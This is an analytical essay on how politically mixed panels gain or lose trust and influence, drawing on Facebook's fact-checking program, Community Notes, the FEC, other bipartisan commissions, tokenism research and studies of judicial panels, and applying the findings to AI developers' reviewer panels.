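In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers were one-sided, and about the same share of Democrats thought they were fair. ABC News' *No more fact-checking for Meta* cited these figures when the US program ended. The Weekly Standard had joined the program more than a year before the survey. The figures cannot show whether its presence had changed anyone's mind, because they come from a single survey that asked about fact-checkers in general, not Facebook's partners. They do show that one conservative partner had not been enough to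 close the gap.

Newer evidence is less direct. In the 2023 survey by Martel and colleagues, four years after Check Your Fact became a partner, Republicans still rated expert panels, including panels of fact-checkers, as less legitimate than Democrats did. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't tell from them whether Republican distrust rose or fell in between. No study appears to have tested whether people knew that Facebook had conservative partners, and if few did, the partners could hardly have affected trust.

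Six months after The Weekly Standard joined, Facebook's Lyons wrote that the company still faced accusations of bias, and wondered whether any set of fact-checkers could be widely recognized as objective.

A case from October 2020 suggests why a checker's conservative credentials may not win conservatives' trust. The Dispatch, a center-right site that Hayes now led, rated an anti-abortion group's claim about Joe Biden and Kamala Harris partly false. Facebook then blocked the group's ads, according to CBS News' *Anti-abortion rights group SBA List claims Facebook blocked its ads*. The Washington Examiner quoted a fellow of the conservative Claremont Institute who accused the site of colluding with Big Tech to censor the ads. The Dispatch soon withdrew the rating and apologized, explaining that it had published an unfinished draft by mistake.

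The critics were right that the rating was unjustified, but some of them treated it as a betrayal when they could have treated it as an editing error by a site broadly on their side. A conservative who rules against conservatives can easily lose the standing among them that made the ruling valuable. Any politically mixed panel has this problem, because the members who are supposed to reassure one side will sometimes have to disappoint it.

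### Why Meta ended the program

When Meta announced the end of the US program in January 2025, Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased", according to *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact* (Sanders, 2025). Kaplan, who had once urged Facebook to bring in The Daily Caller and was now Meta's chief global affairs officer, put it more mildly in a statement quoted by PPC Land. He wrote that experts have "their own biases and perspectives" and that these had influenced what they chose to check and how.

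The fact-checkers disputed the accusation of political bias. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and helped found the IFCN, told OPB (*Meta says it will end fact checking*, 2025) that Zuckerberg knew the partners had signed a code requiring them to be transparent and nonpartisan. In a CNN report carried by KVIA, Alan Duke of Lead Stories, a partner since 2019, said Meta had never questioned his organization about political bias. Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, told ABC News that the accusation came from people who wanted to lie without being contradicted.

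Some of these replies are stronger than others. Fact-checkers who sign a code promise to be fair, but signing doesn't prove that they are. Holan's answer doesn't account for honest conservatives who noticed mistakes, and Hayes told ABC News that mistakes had justified some of the suspicion. Duke's point is the strongest. If Meta had believed for years that its contractors were biased, it would presumably have told them, but instead it raised the matter in public two weeks before Trump returned to office.

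Meta treated its conservative partner no better than the others. Jesse Stiller, managing editor of Check Your Fact, said in Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg’s pivot* that Meta's decision had "blindsided" the site and that it could close in a few months. Including the site also earned the program little credit on the right. A columnist for TheBlaze wrote that nearly all the checkers had been liberal and that the conservative ones had created only "the illusion of balance".

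Critics often tried to prove bias by counting verdicts. Tim Graham of the conservative site NewsBusters found that in the first nine months of 2024, PolitiFact rated statements by Republican officials "mostly false" 88 times and statements by Democrats 31 times. This gap would be strong evidence of bias if both parties made false statements equally often, but Adair argues in a book that Republicans make more of them. PolitiFact's ratings can't settle the disagreement because critics dispute the ratings themselves.

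### Community Notes and the Latin American trial

Meta replaced the US fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system it copied from X. Users write short notes that add context to a post, other users rate the notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Ranking items by this kind of approval instead of total approval is called bridging. Kaplan told Fox News that a post with a note would not lose reach or be penalized.

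The system started slowly. In September 2025, Meta said it had published only 6% of the more than 15,000 notes written so far, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in*. A year later, Meta counted more than 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes, and 200 million people in the US who had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026) objects in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that these figures are little help in judging whether the notes work. If the 50,000 are published notes, as Mündges reads the figure, there was one for every 28 contributors, and people whose notes are never published may stop writing them.

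Professional fact-checking was not extensive either. Iyer's *Meta ends fact-checking, but that's not the issue* cites an estimate of just 302 fact-checks in January 2020. Meta's software also found and labeled nearly identical posts, so the number of labeled posts must have been higher. Still, Community Notes may well cover more claims in the United States than the professionals did. The greater loss is in what follows a correction, since a note slows a false post only by informing the people who read it.

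In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It still works with professional fact-checkers outside the United States, but *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reports that the company suggested this work could end. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts.

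Earlier in the year, the Oversight Board's formal opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, had found that notes could improve discussion if they were numerous, fast and protected against manipulation, but that they could do harm in repressive countries, some elections, and crises. On September 10, 2026, the Board's co-chairs responded to the Latin American trial in a statement. They said that some of the 16 countries had these risk factors and that Meta had not yet sent the Board the criteria it would use to judge them. They also asked Meta to review the US results and share the data with researchers before expanding further.

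Finally, they asked Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. The Oversight Board (2026) pointed out that Meta had told it the two served different purposes, and that notes often rely on the work of fact-checkers. A volunteer who wants to correct a rumor about a vaccine or a ballot needs a reliable article to link to, and there will be fewer of those if Meta's funding disappears.

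### How well balanced crowds judge

A panel of ordinary people from both parties might win trust and still be wrong. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested whether such panels are accurate. Three professional fact-checkers researched and rated the accuracy of 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans online to rate articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence, and averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

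The professionals agreed only moderately with each other: the average correlation between their ratings was about 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Balanced groups of roughly two dozen laypeople or fewer matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched each other. This is impressive for people who had done no research, though it is partly because averaging cancels out individual errors.

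The modest agreement among the professionals also casts doubt on Facebook's decision to let a single checker rate an article. If competent checkers often differ, an article's rating depends partly on who reviews it. A publisher that gets a bad rating will suspect the checker's politics, even when the cause was an ordinary difference in judgment.

A crowd that agrees with the professionals, however, does not reassure a conservative who thinks they are biased. Democrats also agreed with the professionals more than Republicans did. Because the experiment used the professionals' ratings as its standard, it can't show that either group is right, only that a balanced crowd can do the professionals' job at lower cost.

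Evidence from X comes closer to an independent test. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) counted posts that notes had marked as misleading and found 2.3 times as many by Republicans as by Democrats. They found no sign that Republicans outnumbered Democrats on the site. A note needs approval from people who usually disagree, so liberal raters could not have produced this result by themselves. Graham's count of PolitiFact verdicts had a ratio of 2.8 to 1. His figure concerns politicians and the X figure concerns ordinary users, but together they make it much harder to argue that an uneven count proves a checker is biased.

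People seem to trust Community Notes. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed posts to 1,810 Americans and found that both the left and the right trusted notes more than simple warning labels, mainly because notes explain what is wrong with a post, not because users wrote them. Martel and colleagues cite other research in which warning labels worked better when people thought fact-checkers, rather than a crowd of laypeople, had written them. So a developer or platform could get much of the benefit of Community Notes by having professionals explain their verdicts well.

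Notes also reduce sharing, but they often appear too late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that once a note appeared on a post on X, reposts fell to nearly half of what they would otherwise have been. The effect over a post's whole life was much smaller, because most of the sharing had already happened. False claims about the killing of three children helped cause the British riots of 2024. During the riots, notes on X were largely invisible to users, according to research by the think tank Demos described in VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*. Professional fact-checkers were also slow, and Facebook said in 2017 that they took about three days to deal with a story.

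### Ruling alone or ruling together

Facebook's partners were politically mixed as a group, but each made its decisions alone. A publisher saw one verdict from one organization. Seeing the balance required looking at hundreds of verdicts from several organizations, which almost nobody did. On Community Notes, a politically mixed group approves each note, so a conservative whose post receives one knows that people who usually side with conservatives approved it.

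| System | Whose agreement a correction needs | What happens if reviewers disagree | Effect on the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's "disputed" label, 2016–2017 | Two fact-checkers, whatever their politics | No label | A warning, and possibly less reach |
| Facebook's later ratings | One fact-checker | The lighter penalty applies if two have rated the post | Large loss of reach if rated false |
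| Balanced groups in the 2021 experiment | Nobody's; the ratings are averaged | A score somewhere in between | None |
| Community Notes | Raters who usually disagree | No note | A note, with no loss of reach |

Facebook dropped its requirement for a second checker in the same month that The Weekly Standard joined, which was unfortunate, though apparently a coincidence. If Facebook had kept the requirement and insisted that the two checkers lean different ways, The Weekly Standard would have needed a partner such as PolitiFact to agree that the Kavanaugh headline was false. It might well have found one, since a writer at Slate agreed. ThinkProgress would then have had to argue about the headline instead of the magazine.

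It is hard to say how much of the trust in Community Notes comes from joint decisions. Notes also explain more than labels did and penalize a post's author less, and people accept a ruling more easily when it doesn't harm them. If Meta let notes cut a post's reach by 80%, contributors would have more reason to manipulate the ratings, and publishers would have more reason to attack them.

An AI developer can make the same mistake as Facebook even with a balanced list of reviewers. If a conservative reviewer alone approves a model's answers on immigration and a progressive alone approves those on policing, each side will blame an opponent for the answers it dislikes. Requiring both to approve every answer would avoid this. But Community Notes can show no note when the two sides fail to agree, which happens with about 90% of the notes people write on X. A chatbot asked about abortion has to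 respond in some way, and refusing is itself a value choice. A developer that requires joint approval therefore has to decide what the model should do when its reviewers cannot agree.

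## What happens when the law requires party balance on a commission?

Under US law, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance rules, cannot act on one party's votes alone. This makes it hard for either party to use the agency against the other, but it has also produced deadlocks. Since the end of April 2025, the FEC has also had too few members to make any important decision. Laws that require party balance tend to put real opponents on a commission, but whether those opponents have any influence depends on what they can see, how many votes a decision takes and who can remove them.

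### A cap on each party

A party-balance law normally limits how many of a commission's members may belong to one party. Congress passed one as early as 1882, for a commission that kept polygamists from voting in Utah. More than half of the federal agencies run by a board now have such a limit, according to Feinstein and Hemel (2018) in *Partisan Balance With Bite*. A typical agency has five seats, and one party may hold at most three. The president's party can outvote the other two members, who can argue and dissent but cannot block anything.

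By law, no more than three of the Federal Election Commission's six members may belong to one party, and the commission needs four votes to pursue a violation, write a rule or issue formal advice about the law (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them, but in practice party leaders in Congress usually pick them, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal policy institute. The law doesn't guarantee seats to the second party. For example, one commissioner, Steven Walther, called himself an independent, although the Senate's Democratic leader had recommended him and he often voted with the Democrats.

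For a long time the even split caused little trouble. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the FEC tied on 1% of 2,600 enforcement votes, or about 26, in the four years ending in 2007. In the next four years it tied on more than 13% of 760, or about 100.

David Keating and Bradley Smith, a Republican former FEC chairman, give a milder picture in the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* Both work for a group that opposes most limits on campaign spending. They put ties at under 5% of substantive votes in most periods and, rarely, at 20% to 30%. None of these percentages reflects how much each vote matters. A commission could agree on hundreds of late filings and tie on the few cases that determine what wealthy outside groups can do.

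### Paralysis or protection?

Critics of the FEC think its deadlocks amount to a decision not to enforce the law. Ellen Weintraub, a longtime Democratic commissioner, complained to Congress in 2019 that "the advantage always falls to those who want to do less" (quoted in NationofChange's *Federal Election Commission lays bare internal conflicts and challenges*). Holman and Winchester, writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argue in *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing* that the party split has stopped the agency from doing its job in enforcement, audits, regulation and advice.

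Smith and Keating defend the even split, arguing that an odd number of commissioners would let each president control the agency that polices the president's opponents. They also deny that most ties come from favoritism. Republican commissioners have often voted to let a Democrat off while the Democratic commissioners voted to continue the case, because the two sides read the law differently. Robert Bauer, a Democratic election lawyer, similarly told the Senate that much of the criticism ignores good-faith disagreement about what the law means.

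Both sides describe the FEC accurately, but the defense works better when the parties disagree about whom to punish than when they disagree about how much to regulate. If each party wanted to punish only its opponents, the four-vote rule would protect both equally. Trevor Potter, another Republican former chairman, remembers the FEC working in roughly this way. In an account from the Campaign Legal Center, the pro-regulation group he now leads, a colleague agreed to vote against someone on his or her own side and asked Potter to do the same next time, which he did. But when one party wants less regulation in general, a tie gives that party what it wants, so the rule favors its view of the law even while treating individual politicians of both parties fairly.

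The deadlock also ended without a compromise. AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024) describes how one Democrat began voting with the three Republicans to loosen limits on raising and spending money.

Opinions of the four-vote rule also depend on who is president. Potter supported a bill in 2021 that would have given the FEC an odd number of members. In 2025 he and a colleague urged Congress to leave it without enough members to act, because they feared President Trump would use it as a weapon. Smith and Keating call this hypocrisy and ask where Trump would find a fourth vote. He might get one by putting a friendly independent in a seat that would normally go to a Democrat, since only custom prevents this. Potter's change of mind is still a good argument for Smith and Keating's side. Anyone who designs a panel should consider how people they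 distrust could use it.

### An FEC that cannot vote

A tied vote at least puts each commissioner's position on record, but the FEC has not been able to hold an enforcement vote since April 30, 2025. One Republican commissioner left in January to work for Vice President Vance. Trump dismissed Weintraub at the end of that month, though she disputes that the dismissal was legal. A second Republican left when his term ended in April, and the third resigned in October, leaving two Democrats.

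The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, for nine months at most. This time it had no quorum during the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) said the election cycle would probably be the most expensive on record. According to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026), the commission had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters by December 7, 2026. About a third were close to the five-year deadline for civil penalties.

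The Senate was expected to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, who would bring the FEC up to four members. Every important decision takes four votes, so any one member could block such a decision. Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January, and Greenwood reported in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* that former Republican commissioners had warned that Democrats could then hold up Trump's nominees "indefinitely." A cap on each party's seats does not prevent politicians from leaving seats empty.

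### Do presidents appoint real opponents?

A president could obey a party cap and still avoid real opponents by choosing a conservative Democrat or a liberal Republican. One Democrat whom Richard Nixon appointed to the Federal Communications Commission had given $1,100 to Nixon's reelection campaign. Feinstein and Hemel tested how common such appointments were.

Feinstein and Hemel collected the names of 722 people whom presidents appointed to 23 party-balanced agencies between 1979 and 2014, and found usable campaign donation records for 578 of them. A statistical method placed donors who gave to similar candidates close together on a scale from −2, the most liberal, to 2, the most conservative. Feinstein and Hemel then measured the average distance between appointees from each president's party and those from the other party.

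The distance was about 0.8 under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, 1.0 under George H. W. Bush, 1.6 under Bill Clinton, 1.7 under George W. Bush and 1.9 under Barack Obama. From 2000 onward, Democrats appointed by a Republican president were almost indistinguishable from those appointed by a Democratic president, and the same was true of Republicans. So it was reasonable in the 1970s to suspect that the other party's seats went to people who were members in name only, but by the 2000s that suspicion was mostly wrong.

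The explanation they favor is that the parties changed. Conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans were once common, so a president could find a qualified one to appoint. As conservatives gathered in one party and liberals in the other, the supply ran out. The main rival explanation is that senators insist on genuine members of their party. If that were the reason, cross-party appointees should have been ideologically further from the president when the other party controlled the Senate, but they were not. In November 2013, the Senate took away the minority's power to block most nominees. Obama could then have chosen Republicans who were more liberal, but those he appointed over the next year were slightly more conservative than his earlier Republican appointees.

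Donations are an imperfect guide to someone's views, and an ambitious lawyer might donate strategically to win a seat. Feinstein and Hemel checked for this at the Federal Communications Commission and found that members' donations followed a similar pattern before and after their appointment. Their data end before Trump's presidency, and they do not claim that agencies work better when they include real opponents. The same ideological sorting of the parties may have made agreement harder at the Federal Election Commission.

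Presidents can also get around the cap. The US Commission on Civil Rights, which Feinstein and Hemel left out of their data because it has no regulatory power, has eight members, and at most four may belong to one party. In 2003 and 2004, two of its Republicans changed their registration to independent, and George W. Bush appointed two more Republicans. The Justice Department concluded that only members' current registration counted. This kind of workaround seems rare elsewhere. Only seven of the 216 cross-party appointments to the 23 agencies went to independents when the cap ruled out a member of the president's party, and most of those seven had ties to the opposing party.

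### When the president can fire the minority

Putting real opponents on a commission does much less good if the president can fire them. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, was told only that her "continued service" was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

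On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that President Trump's dismissal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter was lawful. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without good reason. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling directly covers only the FTC but leaves similar protections at dozens of agencies legally vulnerable. In a separate case decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court made an exception for Federal Reserve governors.

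The ruling leaves party caps in place, but a cap only limits whom a president may appoint. A president can fire the two opposition members of a five-seat commission, leave their seats empty, and still comply with the cap, even though the three remaining members all belong to one party. When the Court let Slaughter's firing stand while the case continued, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the president could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence" (quoted in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*). Opposition members who keep their seats also have more reason to be careful about dissenting.

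The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still protect the minority by requiring a quorum or a supermajority. If a commission with a 3–2 split needed four votes to act, the president's party would have to persuade someone on the other side. The FEC has long had a rule like this. It stops the president's party from acting alone, but the FEC's recent history shows that a president who wants the commission to do nothing can remove members or decline to replace them.

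### Two commissions that were mixed on paper

Temporary commissions show more clearly which powers a political minority needs. In November 2002 Congress created a commission of five Republicans and five Democrats to investigate the attacks of September 11, 2001. President Bush chose the chair, the Republican former governor Thomas Kean. Democratic leaders in Congress chose the vice chair, the former congressman Lee Hamilton, and each party's congressional leaders filled its remaining seats.

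The 9/11 Commission could subpoena documents and testimony if Kean and Hamilton agreed or if six of the ten members voted for it, so the five Democrats needed only one Republican vote. The commission subpoenaed the Defense Department and the Federal Aviation Administration. Its members shared one staff instead of each party hiring its own, so they argued from the same evidence. All ten endorsed the final report in July 2004.

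To agree unanimously on the report, the members described failures under both Clinton and Bush but avoided saying which president deserved more of the blame, a question that might well have split them.

Trump created the election integrity commission by executive order in May 2017, after claiming without evidence that millions of illegal votes had cost him the popular vote. He appointed its members, who included Democratic and Republican election officials. Vice President Pence chaired it, and Kris Kobach, the Republican secretary of state of Kansas, was vice chair.

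One of the Democrats was Matthew Dunlap, Maine's secretary of state. In June, Kobach asked every state for data on its voters, writing on behalf of the other commissioners. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *Dunlap v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity* (2017), Dunlap said he had heard about the request only hours before it went out. He later learned of the commission's next meeting from an activist group that was going to speak at it. In October he asked for the commission's correspondence and received nothing. After he sued, the commission offered to let him look at some documents in person, but not copy them or take notes.

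Kobach did work with at least one Democrat. William Gardner, New Hampshire's secretary of state, proposed five of the ten speakers for the September meeting and helped Kobach write an agenda that the commission called bipartisan. A chair who can choose which members of the other party to consult can hold a bipartisan meeting without hearing from the one most likely to object.

In December 2017 the judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, ordered the commission to give Dunlap the documents he needed to "fully participate." She held that a member has a stronger right to information than the public and that the commission could not use its bylaws to take that right away. She relied on the case of Victoria Cummock, whose husband had died in an air disaster and who had served on an aviation safety commission in the 1990s. That commission refused to show Cummock documents and left her dissent out of the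 report it gave the president.

Dunlap's victory came too late to matter, because Trump disbanded the commission within weeks, according to American Oversight, the watchdog group that represented Dunlap. In June 2018 the court found that the commission had "never complied" with the order (*Dunlap v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity* (2018)). The dispute was still before the judge in May 2020.

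Democratic leaders appointed the Democrats on the 9/11 Commission, and those members' votes counted when the commission demanded evidence. Trump appointed Dunlap, who had no vote on what he could see. A court could order Dunlap's commission to treat him properly, but it could not make Trump keep the commission going. The 9/11 Commission succeeded partly because the victims' families pressed the government to cooperate, not only because of its formal powers.

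### Can a court require balance?

Dunlap sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which covers committees of outsiders that advise the president or federal agencies. The act requires each committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and free of inappropriate influence from whoever appointed it. A skeptic would probably want the same rule for an AI company's panel. The rule is broader than a party cap because it could require balance between patients and drug companies as well as between Democrats and Republicans.

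It is also much harder to enforce. The act sets no numbers and gives nobody a direct right to sue, so challengers have to find another legal route. Judges disagree about whether they can apply the rule at all. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused to review the membership of trade advisory committees because it saw no legal standard for deciding which viewpoints the committees needed. In 2020 a judge in Washington found that a commission on policing had violated the rule because its members all came from law enforcement. The commission still published its report, with a disclaimer.

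A judge can easily check whether Dunlap received a document, but it is much harder to decide whether a committee has the right mix of opinions, unless the committee is as lopsided as the policing commission was.

### California's screened lottery

California has tried to solve the problem of who chooses the members. In 2008 and 2010 its voters took the power to draw election districts away from the state legislature, whose members had an interest in the result, and gave it to a commission of 14 citizens. Five are Democrats, five are Republicans and four belong to neither party.

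Anyone who meets the requirements can apply, but the rules exclude recent candidates, party officials, lobbyists and large donors. Three state auditors, one from each political group, narrow the applicants to 60, 20 from each group. The four party leaders in the legislature can then strike up to 24 names. A lottery picks the first eight members from the remaining names, and those eight choose the other six. A map needs at least nine votes, including three from each group.

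Party leaders can therefore keep out people they consider hostile but can't put in people who owe them a favor. People outside the two main parties also get a veto, which they lack at the FEC.

The commission has avoided the FEC's deadlocks. In 2011 it approved maps for the state legislature by 13–1 and a congressional map by 12–2, and in 2021 all 14 members approved every map. It helps that the commission has a deadline and that the state's supreme court would have the maps drawn if the commission failed, so nobody can win by blocking everything.

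Republicans challenged California's 2011 maps in the state's supreme court and lost. They then forced a referendum on the state senate map, which 72% of voters chose to keep. The new districts made some seats more competitive. Under the legislature's previous map, only one of the state's 53 congressional seats had changed party in five elections. But the news organization ProPublica reported that Democratic politicians had influenced the 2011 maps by arranging for supposedly local groups to testify for the district lines they wanted. Screening out political insiders may have left the commission with members who were less likely to notice this.

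In November 2025, about 64% of California's voters chose to replace the commission's congressional map through 2030 with one designed to help Democrats, in response to a Republican gerrymander in Texas. The Democrats behind the measure did not attack the commission and promised that it would draw the next map. Voters had accepted the commission's work for more than a decade, but most set its map aside when control of Congress was at stake.

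### What a private AI developer could copy

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could promise party balance without any law. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, is an encouraging example. No statute requires party balance there, but at the time of Feinstein and Hemel's study, presidents had limited any one party to three of the five seats since the 1950s. The opposition members differed from the president's party as much as those at agencies with a legal cap did.

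But a president who breaks such a custom can expect retaliation from senators and from a later president of the other party. A developer that drops its conservative reviewers may get bad publicity, but no opponent will later take over its panel and drop the progressive ones in return. The developer therefore needs to give reviewers who disagree with it, by contract, some of the protection that politicians get from the threat of retaliation.

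| What a minority member needs | Who provides it in government | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the body under review | Opposing party leaders, or a screened lottery | Let outside groups on each side nominate members, or hire an auditor to run a lottery |
| Access to documents | Congress and the courts | Give every member the same access, in a contract the member can enforce |
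| A vote that counts | Rules that require votes from more than one group | Require support from both sides for certain changes to the model's rules |
| Protection from dismissal | Congress, though the Supreme Court has weakened it | Guarantee fixed terms and pay |
| A panel that keeps existing | Congress, for bodies it creates by law | Pay for several years in advance and give up the right to close it early |

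Access to documents would be the easiest right to grant, and a developer that refused it would be hard to take seriously. A conservative reviewer who sees only finished answers about abortion can't tell whether the developer rejected a fairer version. All reviewers, not only those the developer finds agreeable, should be able to see drafts, test results and each other's comments.

Letting each side block decisions is riskier, because a tie helps whoever prefers the status quo. At the Federal Election Commission, that is the side that wants less regulation. On an AI panel, it would usually be the developer, whose existing policy would stay in force. California's arrangement is better because a court takes over the maps if the redistricting commission deadlocks. A developer could similarly agree in advance to let an outside arbitrator choose between the two sides' proposals.

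Contracts are weaker than laws because the developer writes them and can offer reviewers money to give up their rights. The public learned about Dunlap's dispute when he sued, but reviewers who lose a dispute in private can't rely on that happening. They would need the right to publish a dissent without the developer's permission, including after the developer has closed the panel.

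## How do tokenism and capture leave a mixed panel without influence?

Reviewers can have a contract, full access to documents and a balance of political views, and still change nothing. The cause may be tokenism, where a sponsor includes members of a group for show, without the numbers or powers to affect results. It may also be capture, where someone with a stake in the panel's decisions comes to control it. Studies of judges and Wikipedia editors suggest that even one member with opposing views can improve a group's work. But judges and editors work from shared written standards and explain their decisions in public, and AI developers have rarely set up either condition for their reviewers.

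### How a small minority loses its voice

The best-known account of tokenism is *Men and Women of the Corporation* by the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter (1977). Kanter studied a multinational company with 20 women in a sales force of 300. Because there were so few women, colleagues noticed everything they did, which put them under pressure to perform well and avoid trouble. The men exaggerated the differences between the sexes and treated each woman as typical of women in general.

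Kanter blamed rarity itself, so her account should apply to any small minority. She expected the problems to ease as the minority grew to between a fifth and a third of the group, when its members could form alliances. On a ten-member AI panel, a lone conservative would have to speak for all conservatives. Three could disagree with each other, which would show the other members that conservatives hold a range of views.

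Later research casts doubt on the idea that numbers alone determine how tokens fare. Zimmer (1988), in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, criticized the hope that hiring more women would by itself end their difficulties, because that hope overlooks the lower status men gave them. Hewstone, Contarello and colleagues (2006) tested Kanter's theory in universities and found that the proportions of men and women had only limited effects. Status probably matters on a review panel too. A former senator could hold out against nine progressives more easily than an unknown pastor, even if the pastor had two allies.

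### Advice without power

Having equal numbers of reviewers from each side helps little if the whole panel lacks power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, ranked the ways officials involve the public.

| Arnstein's level | Rungs, from the bottom up | What an AI developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | Manipulation, therapy | Set up a panel to win support for a decision it has already made |
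| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Publish its rules, survey the public, or appoint advisers and decide alone |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate the rules with a panel, or let the panel decide some of them |

Google's short-lived council would have been on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder, where people may advise but those in power keep the right to decide. Arnstein put "rubberstamp" committees, whose purpose is to engineer their members' support, on the bottom rung.

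Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification. It ranks arrangements by who decides, so an adviser whose advice the developer nearly always follows ranks no higher than one whose advice it never reads. It also ranks Coyne's evidence role low, even though reviewers in that role inform a decision that the developer openly makes itself. Advice becomes tokenism when the developer lets people believe that the advisers have more influence than they do.

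### When members can serve people like themselves

In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) examines when a group benefits from being represented by its own members. Two of the benefits she finds concern discussion. People who distrust outsiders communicate better with a representative from their own group. And when a group's interests on an issue are "uncrystallized", meaning nobody has worked out a settled position, a representative with the group's experience is more likely to notice what is at stake. The other two benefits concern standing. Seeing members of a long-excluded group in office can counter a belief that the group is unfit to govern, and it can strengthen the group's attachment to the political system.

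The benefits for discussion apply well to an AI panel, because many conservatives distrust technology companies and few people of any party have a settled view of how a chatbot should discuss gender identity with a teenager. The argument about fitness to govern does not apply, since conservatives and progressives have both governed often.

Mansbridge's reasoning depends on shared experience, which a political label does not guarantee. A conservative law professor in Washington may vote like a conservative farmer in Kansas without knowing what would offend the farmer in an AI's answer about religion. One person can in principle supply a missing perspective, but Mansbridge argued that disadvantaged groups often need several members present, because they develop ideas by talking to each other. Her example in *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023) is the Black Maternal Health Caucus in Congress, whose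 new ideas depended on Black women being there to talk to one another.

### What one opposing judge can do

US appeals courts offer a good test of whether a lone opponent matters. Three judges hear each case, and two can outvote the third. The courts assign judges at random, so differences in how panels rule are unlikely to come from the cases they hear.

In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, Cross and Tiller (1998) studied whether panels of the federal appeals court in Washington obeyed *Chevron* in rulings from 1991 to 1995. *Chevron*, a Supreme Court decision that has since been overturned, told judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Cross and Tiller inferred each judge's politics from the party of the appointing president.

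When obeying *Chevron* meant accepting a policy the majority probably disliked, panels of three judges from the same party obeyed in 7 of 21 cases (33%), while panels with one judge from the other party obeyed in 47 of 76 (62%). The first group is small, however. Across all the cases Cross and Tiller analyzed, the gap between same-party and mixed panels was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

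Cross and Tiller call the lone judge a whistleblower, who can point out that the majority is bending the law. They doubt that the majority mainly feared being overturned. The Supreme Court reviews few cases, and Republican majorities often accepted liberal policies even though the Court was itself fairly conservative. More likely, the lone judge made it hard for colleagues to keep believing that the law supported what they wanted.

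In *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, Linkous and Tiller defend the whistleblower theory against Pauline Kim, who argues that a lone judge's influence depends on whether the full appeals court, which can rehear a case, leans the same way as that judge. A lone panelist needs a rule that the others feel bound by if the whistleblower theory is right, or somewhere to appeal if Kim is right.

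### Why lone judges often give way

Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) collected 4,958 panel decisions on contested subjects for *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*. Panels of three Republican appointees ruled in the liberal direction 34% of the time, and replacing one with a Democratic appointee raised this to 39%. Panels of three Democratic appointees did so 61% of the time, and replacing one with a Republican appointee lowered this to 50%.

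The majority also influenced the lone judge. On subjects where party made a difference, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 30% of the time when they sat with two other Republican appointees and 44% when they sat with two Democratic appointees. Democratic appointees did so 63% of the time with two other Democratic appointees and 45% with two Republican appointees, so lone judges from either party cast liberal votes at almost the same rate.

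Sunstein and colleagues suggest that judges who are outnumbered on a panel often sign opinions they would not have written. They may think that two colleagues who agree are probably right. Writing a dissent also takes time, rarely changes the result and can annoy people they will work with for years. They may have won more moderate wording in return for their votes, which would not show up in a count of votes. Reviewers who serve together on an AI panel have the same reasons to go along, so even when a verdict is unanimous, someone may have had an objection and decided it was not worth the trouble of raising.

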